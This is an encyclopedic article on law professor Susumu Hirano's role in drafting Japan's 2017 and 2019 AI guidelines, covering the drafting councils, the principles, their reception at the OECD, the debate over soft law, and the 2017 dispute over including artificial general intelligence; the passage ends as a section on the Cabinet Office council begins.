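# Susumu Hirano and the drafting of Japan's AI guidelines

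## Hirano's posts and the drafting of the two guidelines

Susumu Hirano is a law professor at Chuo University in Tokyo who specializes in product liability, the law on who pays when a product injures someone. From 2016 he held senior posts on expert councils that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications convened to work out how people should build and use AI. That work produced two documents. The Development Guidelines of July 2017 (officially the "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions") contain nine principles for AI developers. The Utilization Guidelines of August 2019 contain ten principles for those who use AI or provide AI services. Both are soft law, meaning they are supposed to guide conduct but have no legal force and carry no penalties. In April 2024 the government merged them into a single text for businesses, which it still updates.

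Hirano came to the subject from company legal departments. According to Chuo University's profile of him, *平野 晋 Susumu Hirano*, he studied law at Chuo and in 1984 joined Fuji Heavy Industries, the maker of Subaru cars, where he worked on product liability suits. He later graduated from Cornell Law School and was admitted to the New York bar. After short spells at two law offices, he moved in 1995 to the NTT group, Japan's former telephone monopoly, where his last post was general counsel of its mobile carrier, NTT DoCoMo. Chuo hired him as a professor in October 2004, and in 2019 he became dean of its new Faculty of Global Informatics. He has written books on American tort law, American contract law and the law of robots. The ministry's project concerned both machines that injure people and telecommunications networks, the subjects he had worked on in the twenty years before he became an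 academic.

### The study groups and the proposal at Takamatsu

According to Souichirou Kozuka, a law professor at Gakushuin University, the project began in early 2015, when the ministry convened a study group of twelve engineers, economists and industry representatives, with no lawyers among them (*Japan's Response to New Technologies*, 2018). The group recommended assessing the effects and risks of increasingly intelligent information technology, and in February 2016 the ministry's research institute set up a larger council to do so.

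The council's draft founding outline, the ministry's *ＩＣＴインテリジェント化影響評価検討会議 開催要綱（案）* (2016), lists 36 names. Osamu Sudo, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, was chair, and Hirano was an ordinary member. The chair could appoint a deputy from among the members, but the outline names none. Kozuka gives the membership as 47, including one adviser, so the council had presumably grown. It now included several lawyers, and it split into three groups on the economy, on society and people, and on legal risk. It soon changed its name to the Conference to Examine Networked AI. "AI networking" was the ministry's term for the linking of AI systems to networks and to one another. Much in the later guidelines makes sense only if one pictures many systems from different makers acting on each other's outputs.

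Barely two months after the council's start, in April 2016, the G7's information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, proposed that they begin work on an international guideline for AI research and development. The handout, the ministry's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, pointed to the guidelines on privacy and security of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as precedents. It listed eight principles:

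- **Transparency:** people can explain and verify what an AI network system does.
- **User assistance:** the system helps its users and gives them suitable chances to choose.
- **Controllability:** humans can control the system.
- **Security:** the system is robust and dependable.
- **Safety:** the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
- **Privacy:** the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
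- **Ethics:** those who research and develop AI respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
- **Accountability:** researchers and developers answer to users and other stakeholders.

Takaichi later reported that the other countries had agreed to take the international discussion forward. This fell short of agreement on the principles, and the ministry still had to produce a text for discussion.

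### How eight principles became nine

For this the ministry set up the Conference toward AI Network Society ("the Conference"), which first met on 31 October 2016. Kozuka counts 34 members and four advisers. Sudo was again chair, and Hitoshi Mitomo of Waseda University was vice-chair. The ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議及び分科会構成員一覧*, a list of members from after April 2017, includes Hirano as one of several executive members (*kanji*). The Conference included professors and executives of NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Microsoft, IBM and Google. Hirano chaired the 38-person subcommittee on R&D principles, which did the drafting. Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo chaired a parallel subcommittee on impact assessment.

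Takaichi opened the first meeting by asking for a draft that Japan could take into international talks, with explanations attached to the principles. The ministry's summary minutes, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 第１回 議事概要* (2016), give each speaker a few lines. Hirano expected future AI to consist of many systems entangled in complicated ways, so he wanted the discussion to cover interconnectivity and interoperability, as well as what people should watch for when using AI. Shuya Hayashi, a law professor at Nagoya, went further and proposed a framework for the use of AI as a second pillar beside the development guidelines. Others worried about overreach, including Toshiya Jitsuzumi, Hirano's colleague at Chuo, who argued that nobody could foresee enough to settle the details and that later generations should have a say in them.

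Hirano's subcommittee met eight days later. He gave the first of five presentations, speaking about the eight principles and Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. He also brought up the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill someone and the only choice is whom. According to the ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開発原則分科会 第１回 議事概要* (2016), Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University, objected that humans cannot solve such problems either, and that requiring AI to solve them would hold back its development. Ohya saw a more modest purpose for the principles, which was to ensure that somebody was responsible after an accident.

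The members also had to choose between layouts for the guidelines. Hirano, a former general counsel, favoured a hybrid of two alternatives because, he said, international contracts often take that form. This is one of the few places where the minutes show him arguing for a particular drafting choice.

The ministry then invited public comments on the main issues until 31 January 2017, according to its *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017). By 20 April there was a draft. The Conference's secretariat, which the ministry's research institute ran, presented it to the subcommittee, and the members went through it. The ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開発原則分科会 第４回 議事概要* (2017) makes it possible to follow a few of their requests into the published text:

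- George Shishido, the subcommittee's deputy chair, found it confusing to have principles followed by "points to note", since the principles were themselves points to note. He suggested calling the second part a commentary. The published guidelines have a part with the title "Comments on the Principles".
- Koichi Hori, an engineer and the subcommittee's technical adviser, asked for property to join life and body in the notes on safety, and Shishido agreed. Property is in the published comments.
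- Hori also wanted to delete a phrase about harm "through actuators", the parts with which a machine moves things, because a system that destroys information can do harm without moving anything. The phrase stayed.

Such records can show that a member asked for a change and that the final text includes it, but not who wrote the sentences, and in this case the secretariat brought the draft to the meeting. The April minutes record no remarks by Hirano, who attended as chair, though he may just have been busy running the meeting. The published text most closely matches his recorded words in the ninth principle, on collaboration between AI systems, which uses two terms he had used in October, "interconnectivity" and "interoperability". But the secretariat had presented its own agenda before he spoke, and a project about AI networking would probably have covered the topic without him.

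The Conference released the Development Guidelines on 28 July 2017 as part of its annual report, according to the ministry's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The new principle of collaboration came first in the list. Kozuka explains that under this principle, developers should share the information that lets systems work together, follow international standards where these exist, and license the relevant patents on open and fair terms. They should also watch for risks that arise only when their system interacts with someone else's.

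The other eight principles kept their names, but their wording changed. The 2016 handout refers to "ensuring" controllability. In the 2017 text, as the OECD's *AI R&D Guidelines* reproduces it, developers should "pay attention to" controllability. Accountability changed from something to accomplish to something developers should make efforts to fulfil. Translation may explain part of this, but both changes weaken the obligation, which suits a non-binding document. The safety principle, however, became broader, covering property as well as life and body.

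The comments are more concrete than the principles. The comments on controllability mention human supervision and the option of shutting a system down or disconnecting it from the network. The privacy comments call for an impact assessment in advance, and the ethics comments call for measures against unfair discrimination that stems from prejudice in the training data.

### Self-regulation induced by the state

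Japanese ministries normally take important laws and policies to formal statutory councils (*shingikai*). For narrower topics, a senior official can set up an ad hoc study group. The Conference was less formal than either, since the ministry's research institute ran it rather than a policy section. Kozuka thinks this informality shaped the result in two ways. The members could start from a picture of a desirable society, which they called the "Wisdom Network Society", rather than from a compromise between interested parties, as an ordinary council would have. They could also write about self-driving cars and medicine, which other ministries are responsible for.

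The drawback of the second freedom was that other parts of the government produced their own texts on the same subjects. In March 2018, for example, a transport ministry group reported that the existing liability scheme for car accidents needed modification but no radical restructuring. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates across ministries, started its own council on AI principles that spring and used the Development Guidelines as one of its working materials.

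Kozuka classifies the guidelines as "state-induced self-regulation". He uses the term for cases where the government wants the public to trust a new technology but fears that early legislation would stifle it, so it gets the industry to commit to non-statutory norms. The Asilomar principles of the same period were also voluntary, but academics and industry leaders drafted them privately, whereas a ministry convened the drafters of the Japanese guidelines.

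Two gaps in the text support his reading. It does not address legal liability, and it has no provisions on enforcement, so a developer who fails to build in privacy "by design" faces no stated consequence. Kozuka infers that the drafters did not want to prejudge court decisions. The minutes support him to some extent, because they show that the members were aware of the liability question, which the published principles omit. Ohya raised responsibility for accidents in November 2016, and in April 2017 the philosopher Minao Kukita asked who would compensate victims and investigate causes.

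Kozuka tentatively suggests that the state may have involved itself in voluntary guidelines to give developers a safe harbour, since every principle is addressed to them. A developer who followed the guidelines would not escape liability, but could at least show that it had not acted from a bad motive. Kozuka is guessing from the form of the text and cites no drafter who gave that reason. The explanation is also slightly hard to reconcile with the vagueness of the principles, since "pay attention to security" gives a developer very little to prove compliance with.

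### Guidelines for AI that keeps learning

The Development Guidelines mostly cover the period before the developer hands the system over. The OECD's *AI Utilisation Guidelines* (2025), Japan's entry in the OECD's policy database, explains why the Conference thought a second text was necessary. An AI system may keep learning from data while people use it, which may change its outputs and even its own program. What it does after delivery therefore depends partly on who gives it data and what data they give it.

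The 2017 text had touched on this. Kozuka reads its transparency principle as giving developers no excuse if a self-learning system becomes harmful after they have finished coding, and as requiring them to make it possible to check afterwards how the system learned. But those duties fall only on the developer. In November 2016, Maruyama, a member of Hirano's subcommittee, had instead concluded that because development and operation are inseparable in machine learning, the guidelines for both should form a single whole, but the Conference wrote two separate sets.

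The second set of guidelines took two years. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *報告書2018（案）* (2018) outlines the 2018 draft, which had provisional principles and a list of open points under each. Meanwhile, the Cabinet Office's council first met in May 2018, with Sudo as chair and Hirano among the members, according to the Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). The council's seven "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" appeared in March 2019 and encouraged each company to adopt its own principles for developing and using AI. This gave the ministry a clearer purpose for its second text, which was to show companies how to do that.

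The finished Utilization Guidelines have ten principles, which the Conference's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) sets beside worked examples. Seven correspond to principles of 2017: collaboration, safety, security, privacy, transparency, accountability, and human dignity and individual autonomy, which had been "ethics". Three are new:

- **Proper utilization:** users keep AI within a suitable scope and divide the work sensibly between people and machines.
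- **Data quality:** users and data providers look after the data from which a system learns.
- **Fairness:** service providers, business users and data providers watch for bias in a system's judgments and try to prevent unfair discrimination.

Fairness, which had been a remark under ethics in 2017, became a separate principle. Controllability and user assistance were no longer headings, though much of controllability falls under proper utilization, which covers human intervention.

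The larger novelty is that the text divides duties by role and by phase. It distinguishes companies that provide AI services, businesses that only use them, consumers, and data suppliers, and it identifies the phases, from building a system to operating it, in which each principle matters. The amount of care expected depends on who operates the system. A business that uses AI without operating it need not take as much care as one that does, but should promptly ask the developer or provider to act when something goes wrong. A consumer who operates a system may owe as much care as a provider.

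One of the worked examples is a system that judges from images whether someone may be about to commit a crime. Data collectors should not single out residents of particular districts, and labelers should keep their personal impressions out of the labels. In the other example, a self-driving car, the parties should share the conditions under which control passes from the AI to the human. According to the overview, the principles also conflict with each other. For instance, keeping more logs helps transparency but costs money and raises new security and privacy concerns.

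A footnote defines accountability to include compensation "as needed", once it is clear who is responsible. This partly addresses Kozuka's 2018 complaint that the Development Guidelines came close to reducing accountability to a duty to explain. By 2019 he was a member of the Conference and of the committee below it, but the member lists don't connect him to the footnote.

### Hirano's later offices and the merged guidelines

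Hirano chaired that committee, the AI Governance Review Committee. The ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2019), a member list annexed to the draft of the 2019 report, lists him as its chair. He therefore chaired a drafting body under the Conference for each of the two guidelines, first the subcommittee on R&D principles in 2016 and 2017, and then this committee when the Utilization Guidelines came out. His university profile is consistent with this and describes him as an executive member and subcommittee chair from October 2016. It also records his work on the OECD's expert group on AI in 2018 and 2019.

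Hirano was not yet vice-chair of the Conference when the two guidelines were drafted. The ministry's membership lists, each titled *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, show Mitomo as vice-chair on 22 December 2021 and Hirano in the post on 28 June 2023. Hirano therefore became vice-chair between those dates, well after both texts were finished, and describing him as the vice-chair who drafted the guidelines conflates two periods. In the list of 1 November 2025, Sudo is still chair of the Conference, and Hirano is both its vice-chair and chair of the governance committee.

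After 2019 the Conference focused on asking companies what they were doing in practice, and in 2022 it reviewed its own two guidelines. The Conference's *Report 2022* (2022) gives three reasons for the review: several years had passed, many other bodies in Japan and abroad had issued principles, and some companies' good practice had already gone beyond the guidelines.

By then the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had issued its own governance guidelines, which left businesses with three government documents to consult. In April 2024 the two ministries combined all three into the AI Guidelines for Business. The OECD's database now lists the Utilization Guidelines as inactive. The current edition, version 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026, after the AI Promotion Act of 2025 came into effect. The merged text remains soft law. The ministries argue in the preface to *AI Guidelines for Business*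 (2026) that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation.

The merged guidelines divide businesses into developers, providers and business users. The 2019 text had also given duties to consumers and data providers, but the merged guidelines no longer address them and instead make the businesses that develop, provide or use AI responsible for the data. The boundary between development and use has also moved. Under version 1.2, a developer's responsibilities continue after a model goes into operation and include further training to adapt it to new circumstances and keep its behaviour in line with human intentions.

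## Explaining the principles abroad, 2016 to 2021

Hirano began presenting the principles abroad before his subcommittee had redrafted them. On 17 November 2016, nine days after the subcommittee first met, he spoke in Paris at the Technology Foresight Forum. The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy holds the forum every two years, and member countries choose its subject. They chose AI for 2016 with strong support from Japan's communications ministry, according to the OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016* (2016).

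### The Paris talk and the bridge case

The organisers gave him very little time. Hirano (2016), in *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告*, told the Conference a month later that they had asked him to finish in about nine minutes and 40 seconds. He began with the ministry's forecast of how AI networking would develop, which the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017) gives in four stages:

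1. AI systems work alone, independently of the internet.
2. AI systems form networks and coordinate with each other in various sectors of society.
3. AI extends people's physical and intellectual abilities.
4. People and the AI network live side by side.

Thought-controlled robots were one possible result of this. From the second stage on, it becomes hard to tell whose system caused an accident.

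He then presented Takaichi's eight principles. The ministry had modelled them on the OECD's privacy guidelines, which also contain eight, so the audience would have recognised the format.

To show what the principles were for, Hirano applied them to a hypothetical "bridge case", in which a driverless car must either minimize casualties or protect its occupants. The case is a variant of the trolley problem, which he had already raised in Tokyo. He relied on transparency, one of the eight principles.

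Transparency helps at two points. Before the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must be able to explain which outcome the car will favour, and buyers or regulators can object. After a crash, investigators can use records to check whether the car followed that rule or misjudged the situation, for instance by failing to detect a pedestrian. Without those records, they might be unable to tell a deliberate design choice from a malfunction, which matters a great deal in deciding who should pay.

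But transparency doesn't determine which outcome the car should favour, since a car that always protects its occupants could be as transparent as one that always minimizes casualties. The safety principle doesn't determine this either, because it covers both users and third parties, and the case assumes that the car cannot protect everyone. One could read the principle of user assistance as a reason to let the owner choose, but then the people outside the car would have no say. Ohya's objection in Tokyo, that humans cannot solve such problems either, therefore still applied. Hirano's use of the case is compatible with that objection if he was only asking for the car's rule to be open to inspection.

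Even that is difficult in practice. According to minutes from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, a member named Yuasa supported the transparency principle at the subcommittee's December meeting but asked who would pay to store the logs and where they would be kept. Japanese law could hardly reach logs on a foreign server. Keeping logs also went against the usual privacy advice to keep as few as possible. Another member, Takahashi, suggested simulation tests as further evidence. The ministry also recorded that two days later, at the full Conference, a member named Endo argued that transparency becomes very difficult once people leave the whole decision to AI. He preferred to have AI make suggestions and humans decide. That would not help much in the bridge case, where there is no time to consult anyone.

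Speakers in Paris had similar doubts. Lynette Webb of Google described a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well people can understand it. Tatsuya Kurosaka, a member of Hirano's subcommittee, proposed aiming for "reasonable transparency", which users and experts would work out together.

Hirano returned to the choice itself in his slides *Softlaw v. Hardlaw*, from about early 2022. He discussed the rules for automated driving that a German ethics commission had proposed in 2017, which he read as a form of "absolute deontology", meaning that some duties hold whatever the consequences. He compared them with the results of the Moral Machine experiment, a large study of public preferences published in *Nature* in 2018. The public strongly favoured sacrificing a few people to save many, but the German rules left open whether a car may do so. The rules also prohibited distinctions by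 age, whereas the public strongly preferred to spare children. Hirano documented the conflict in the slides but did not propose a rule for the car.

### Two accounts of the meeting

Hirano reported to the Conference that some of the audience had to stand, and that he felt opinion in the room was broadly favourable to Japan's eight principles. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, spoke approvingly of Japan's efforts in his opening remarks. According to Hirano, Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy division, closed the meeting with a plan that took Japan's proposal as its starting point. The OECD and Japan would hold a joint symposium in September or October 2017, and the committee would discuss the matter that November. If countries reacted well, the OECD would start work towards a formal recommendation in 2018.

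The OECD's own summary gives much the same timetable and the same condition, but describes Japan's role differently. According to the summary, Carblanc said that the OECD "could consider" guidance or a draft recommendation. Either would build on work in countries such as Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom, and on private initiatives such as the industry-backed Partnership on AI.

The summary partly supports Hirano's impression of the mood. Several participants encouraged the OECD to write general guidelines on AI, and transparency was one of the strongest themes of the day. But support for guidelines was not necessarily support for these eight principles, and other participants had brought their own lists. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, recommended a British set of robotics principles. Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft cited six principles from her company's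 chief executive, and Jonathan Sage of IBM named four policy priorities.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Hirano was reporting to the ministry whose proposal he had presented, and the OECD had reasons not to single out one member country. However, the speakers reviewed the OECD's summary before publication, so it is probably the more reliable account of what Carblanc promised.

Accounts of the Takamatsu meeting differ in a similar way. Hirano told the Paris audience that the G7 countries had agreed with Takaichi's proposal. The OECD's event page describes the ministers' joint declaration more narrowly, saying that they agreed to facilitate research and development in information technology, including AI, and stressed that policy should take account of its wider effects.

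### Washington, Tokyo and Paris again

On 12 January 2017 Hirano gave the opening keynote at a half-day conference in Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S.-Japan Alliance Engagement* (2017). His talk was titled "Policy Issues for AI Networking and Guiding Principles for AI Development". Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University and a member of Hirano's subcommittee, spoke on a later panel, as did an official from the ministry's research institute.

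The purpose was partly diplomatic. According to Chuo University's *Prof. Hirano gives speech at Carnegie Endowment in D.C* (2017), Hirano outlined the Japanese proposal and the need for the United States and other countries to approve it. The university also wrote that the G7 ministers' meeting had approved the panels' results and that the OECD had "started discussions toward adoption". This was much stronger than what Carblanc had said in either account. The university published the article on 9 February 2017, one day before the date on the OECD's far more cautious summary.

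The same article describes Hirano as a former vice chairman of a ministry panel. The panel was presumably the council of early 2016, since his slides for the Washington talk list him as its acting chairperson. He seems to have held a deputy's post there years before he became vice-chair of the Conference.

In March the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications held its own international forum in Tokyo, where Hirano reported on the draft guidelines. The other speakers included Edward Felten, a former White House technology official, Eric Horvitz of the Partnership on AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology. The ministry summed up the discussion as favouring a non-regulatory, non-binding approach.

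The ministry co-sponsored the conference that Carblanc had announced, which took place in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017. Hirano lists it among international events in his later slides but doesn't specify his role. By then many of the themes were widely shared. According to the OECD's conference summary, *AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies*, participants broadly agreed on the need for national and international policy frameworks, and wanted safeguards to keep AI "human-centric". Their main concerns included transparency, discrimination, privacy, liability and safety.

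### AIGO and the OECD principles

The OECD then set up AIGO, its expert group on AI, to prepare principles. Hirano's slides *AI's ELSI*, from about February 2021, list three of its meetings, on 24–25 September and 12 November 2018 in Paris and on 16–17 January 2019 at MIT. The outcome was still open when the work began, and on 10 October 2018 two OECD officials, Perset and Nishigata (2018), put a question mark after "OECD Council Recommendation on AI" in *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

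Hirano and Sudo represented Japan in a group of more than 50 members, according to the OECD's list of participants. A South Korean vice-minister chaired the group, and its four subgroup moderators came from Mexico, Slovenia, the United States and a French research institute. Companies such as Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI were also represented, along with trade unions and privacy campaigners. Hirano therefore took part directly in the work, but so did many others, and the list does not record whose arguments prevailed.

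The OECD adopted its recommendation in May 2019. Scrapbox's *OECDのAI原則*, a page of online notes, reproduces the short version of the recommendation's five principles. The table compares them with the Japanese principles and with the lists that other speakers brought to Paris in November 2016.

| OECD principle, 2019 | Closest Japanese principles | Other lists at the 2016 forum |
|---|---|---|
| AI should benefit people and the planet through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No separate principle | Microsoft: AI should assist humanity |
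| Respect for the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, with safeguards such as human intervention | Ethics and controllability (2017); human dignity, fairness and proper utilization (2019) | Microsoft: dignity, protection against bias, and humans able to undo harm; British principles: compliance with existing law |
| Transparency, so that people can understand and challenge results | Transparency | Microsoft and IBM: transparency |
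| Robustness, security and safety throughout a system's life | Safety and security | IBM and British principles: safety and security |
| Accountability of those who develop, deploy or operate AI | Accountability | Microsoft: algorithmic accountability; British principles: a legal person as clear owner |

Most of the overlap between the Japanese and OECD principles is weak evidence of Japanese influence, because transparency, safety, security and accountability were each on other lists in November 2016, before the OECD started drafting. The Japanese principle of collaboration between AI systems would have been the best evidence, but it has no counterpart among the five OECD principles. User assistance has none either, and privacy has no separate heading.

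Some of the common ground may also have come to Japan from elsewhere. For *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), James Wright interviewed three members of the committees that drafted Japan's principles. One of them said the Conference had combined existing principles from sources including the IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States, and the Future of Life Institute. This can only be a partial explanation, because Japan presented its eight principles in April 2016, before the institute published its best-known list, the Asilomar principles, in early 2017. But it could account for changes made after that.

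All three of Wright's interviewees nonetheless said that the Japanese texts had influenced the OECD's principles. In his 2021 slides, Hirano similarly traces Japan's influence to the G7 and the OECD, and from there to the G20. The last step is well documented, since the G20 ministers stated in June 2019 that they had drawn their AI principles from the OECD's. The evidence for the first step is stronger for Japan's influence on the agenda than on the text. The OECD official Sheehan told the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT that the organisation's work on AI had begun in 2016 "with a good push from Japan". An OECD timeline in *AISIS outcomes* also starts with the Takamatsu meeting.

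The case is weaker for the format. The preamble to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites the privacy guidelines, but it also cites OECD texts on cryptography, digital security and online consumer protection, so the citation looks routine.

### Soft law as a way to persuade the public

In Washington, Hirano had also explained why Japan wanted non-binding principles. He expected engineers to be suspicious, and quoted the legal scholar Derek Bok's remark that engineers make the pie grow larger while lawyers only decide how to carve it up. He answered that people feared mass unemployment and AI that nobody could control, predict or understand. Somebody had to persuade them to accept AI, he argued, and soft law could help. In the same talk, he described AI as central to the Abe government's plan for economic growth.

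In the 2021 slides, Hirano placed Japan's non-binding norms between the approaches of Europe and America. He described Europe as following the precautionary principle, under which lawmakers restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. He described America as following "permissionless" development, in which companies go ahead and courts deal with any damage afterwards. He connected this contrast to legal history. Continental Europe relies on statutes that set rules in advance, while American law develops through cases. Japan drew heavily on continental law before the Second World War and on American law after it. He put a question mark beside the United Kingdom.

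The scheme may be too neat. Under voluntary guidelines, a company in Japan needs no more permission than it would in the United States as Hirano describes it. Japan adds a written statement, in advance, of what the government expects. The American approach does have enforcement, because a manufacturer that injures someone can lose a lawsuit, as Hirano knows well from his own field. Japan has a product liability statute too, so the guidelines operate alongside binding law on accidents. The gap in binding law is wider for harms that liability law handles badly, such as opaque or discriminatory decisions.

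By 2022 the European Commission had proposed its AI Act, and Hirano gave a fuller defence of soft law. He argued that new technologies change quickly, so a detailed statute may soon be obsolete, and one passed too early may deter innovations that could save many lives. He added that fear makes people ignore how unlikely an accident is and what benefits they are giving up, citing some countries' refusal to import food from Fukushima even when it was not radioactive. He also argued that regions fear different risks and that Japan did not have to share European values in every respect. He acknowledged soft law's "lack of enforceability" as a drawback and considered the European proposals worth studying.

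These arguments don't fit together perfectly. If public fear of AI is mostly irrational, principles that calm people are useful even if companies change nothing. But if some of the fear is justified, the principles have to change what companies do, and the lack of enforcement is a serious problem. Hirano named loss of control and lack of transparency among the public's worries, and his guidelines treat both as real risks.

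### The charge of ethics-washing and Shimpo's alternative

Wright argues that the Japanese approach amounts to ethics-washing, in which the government adopts admirable principles that leave practice unchanged and make regulation seem less urgent. He bases this on official documents from 2014 to 2023 and on his three interviews, each about an hour long. He writes that the principles contain few concrete details or definitions and no means of enforcement. He adds that they treat ethical problems as future ones, although present problems, such as discrimination against women, need attention. By his count, men made up 95 percent of the Conference.

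Wright comes closest to Hirano's argument when he describes an earlier episode. In 2014 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence provoked an outcry by putting a humanoid maid on the cover of its journal. The society set up an ethics committee, whose 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism. One committee member said the guidelines should reassure the public that researchers "are not mad scientists". Several of the same experts worked on the ministry's Conference. Wright objects to treating ethics as a way of correcting public misunderstanding, and the same objection could also be made to Hirano's statement that soft law could help persuade people to accept AI.

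The interviews also suggest less calculated reasons for the vague wording. One drafter recalled that computer scientists thought humans would be unable to control future AI, while legal scholars insisted that humans must control it. Both sides could accept abstract soft law. Another interviewee attributed the phrase "AI network society" to a struggle among three ministries over responsibility for AI, since a ministry in charge of telecommunications could claim networks as its own.

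Wright makes a strong case that the principles lacked enforcement, which Hirano concedes, and that they were meant to reassure. The case about their effects is weaker. Showing that the principles delayed regulation would require evidence that the government would otherwise have regulated, and three interviews with drafters provide little evidence of what companies did. The subcommittee's arguments over logs and emergency stops also seem to have been more than public relations, though nothing in the final text obliged companies to act on them. Hirano, in turn, cited no evidence for his claim that published principles make people more willing to accept AI.

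Shimpo criticized the guidelines from inside the project. In December 2016 he had already asked the subcommittee how to make them effective, pointing out that the OECD puts indirect pressure on member countries by asking them to report on how they carry out its guidelines. In *Have Our General AI Principles Worked?*, Shimpo (2020) went further and argued that Japan should start to treat AI principles as laws and regulations, either by passing a basic law on AI or by having the government issue rules that incorporate the principles. His precedent was again the OECD's privacy guidelines, which were also non-binding but which countries then referred to in their own legislation.

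This weakens the case for soft law as a lasting arrangement, because the ministry's own model succeeded partly because it became law. His argument about obsolescence also applies less to a basic law than to detailed technical rules. A duty to be able to explain a car's decision would go out of date more slowly than a rule about what its logs must contain. But under a general duty, courts would have to decide what counts as an adequate explanation, and companies would face the uncertainty that Hirano wanted to spare them.

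## The dispute over covering artificial general intelligence

In July 2017, when the Development Guidelines were almost finished, IBM Japan objected to a phrase in the definition of AI. According to the draft, AI "could include" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a broad range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The Conference kept AGI in. In a 2021 law journal article, *汎用ＡＩのソフトローと〈法と文学〉*, Hirano defended that decision and his habit of using science fiction to explain the dangers of AI.

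The article treats two disputes as one. IBM Japan made its objection to the Conference, and the minutes of those meetings contain no argument about fiction. The AI company Preferred Networks and the business federation Keidanren made the complaints about fiction and unrealized technology in May 2018, to a separate Cabinet Office council that was about to start work on its own principles.

### IBM Japan's objection

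Hirano's article leaves the company unnamed, but the ministry's minutes identify it. The two subcommittees met jointly on 20 July 2017, and a special adviser to IBM Japan told them that "could include" meant practically the same as "includes". The adviser's case, as the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications summarized it, had three parts:

- Nobody knew what AGI would be like or what risks it would carry, so the drafters had nothing definite to write rules about.
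- The guidelines were non-binding, but a company that meant to comply with them would still have to restrict its research. It was also unclear what other countries would make of the text once Japan had put it forward for international discussion.
- Waiting would cost little, because the Conference could take up AGI when it was clearly in prospect.

The second point is the strongest, because large companies often treat official guidance as binding and the ministry did want other governments to adopt the text.

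Ohya, the Keio law professor, replied that if AGI was remote, covering it could not hinder anyone's current work. If it later did, the Conference could amend the guidelines. He also expected AGI to be more dangerous than specialized AI, because a system without a fixed purpose is harder to predict. He wanted to include AGI from the start and remove it once it had proved safe.

His first argument is appealing but not fully convincing. Hori, the subcommittee's technical adviser, pointed out at the same meeting that research groups were already working towards AGI. Guidelines could affect those researchers immediately, even if AGI was decades away. Another member, Watanabe, came closer to the real difficulty by asking whether every principle should apply to basic research that nobody intends to put into use. For example, a laboratory experiment has little need to work with other companies' systems.

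A member named Itakura argued that having no guidelines for AGI could chill research more than having them. Company lawyers and university ethics committees would then have to decide on AGI projects. Because they are not AI experts, he said, they might act on a vague impression that AGI is dangerous and be stricter than the guidelines. He also feared that developers would call ordinary systems AGI to escape the principles.

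Some members looked for a compromise. Google's representative suggested moving AGI to a passage on matters for future consideration. Ema, another member, noted that foreign bodies such as the Future of Life Institute covered AGI but treated it separately. Ema suggested keeping it in the definition and distinguishing it in the section on scope. IBM Japan's adviser was willing to consider either proposal. Kondo, who represented consumers, was less patient. She considered the principles common sense and thought that developers who could not agree to them would make users uneasy.

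### The decision of 25 July

The full Conference met five days later. By then the draft report described IBM Japan's position, and Hirano wanted Kondo's reply printed beside it. He also rejected the position, arguing that leaving AGI out would free its developers from all nine principles.

IBM Japan's representative, this time the deputy head of its Tokyo research laboratory, answered that the company was not asking for that. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the company wanted the guidelines to refer simply to "AI" and the accompanying report to set out the different opinions on AGI. Hirano's article reproduces much of this meeting, including his own remarks, but omits this answer.

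The omission makes the two sides look further apart than they were. The guidelines defined AI software by its ability to change its outputs or its own program by learning during use. That definition does not depend on how many tasks the software can do, so the word "AI" alone would probably have covered an AGI that learns. IBM Japan's wording would have removed the explicit mention of AGI, which could have been cited against anyone who claimed that AGI was a special case. But the company's adviser had spoken on 20 July of leaving AGI for later, so Hirano had some reason to read the request as an attempt to exclude it.

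Most of the other recorded speakers wanted AGI covered. Ohya repeated that uncertainty was a reason to include AGI. Hori did not want Japan to appear to retreat at the last moment. Nakagawa, an AI researcher at the institute RIKEN, doubted that anyone could usefully separate general from specialized AI, and thought both should follow the principles. NTT Data's representative accepted inclusion because the text was non-binding and open to revision. Yamamoto, a constitutional lawyer at Keio, thought basic guidelines might even help AGI research.

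The minutes record no vote. Sudo, the chair, announced at the end of the meeting that he, Hirano, Shiroyama and others would settle the wording. Hirano, who had just argued for one side, therefore helped to finish the disputed passage. The Conference published the guidelines three days later, and they still covered AGI.

### Preferred Networks and Keidanren before the Cabinet Office's council

Ohya, Hori, Nakagawa, Kondo and Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks sat with Hirano on the Cabinet Office's council. Maruyama had drafted a written opinion for its first meeting on 8 May 2018.

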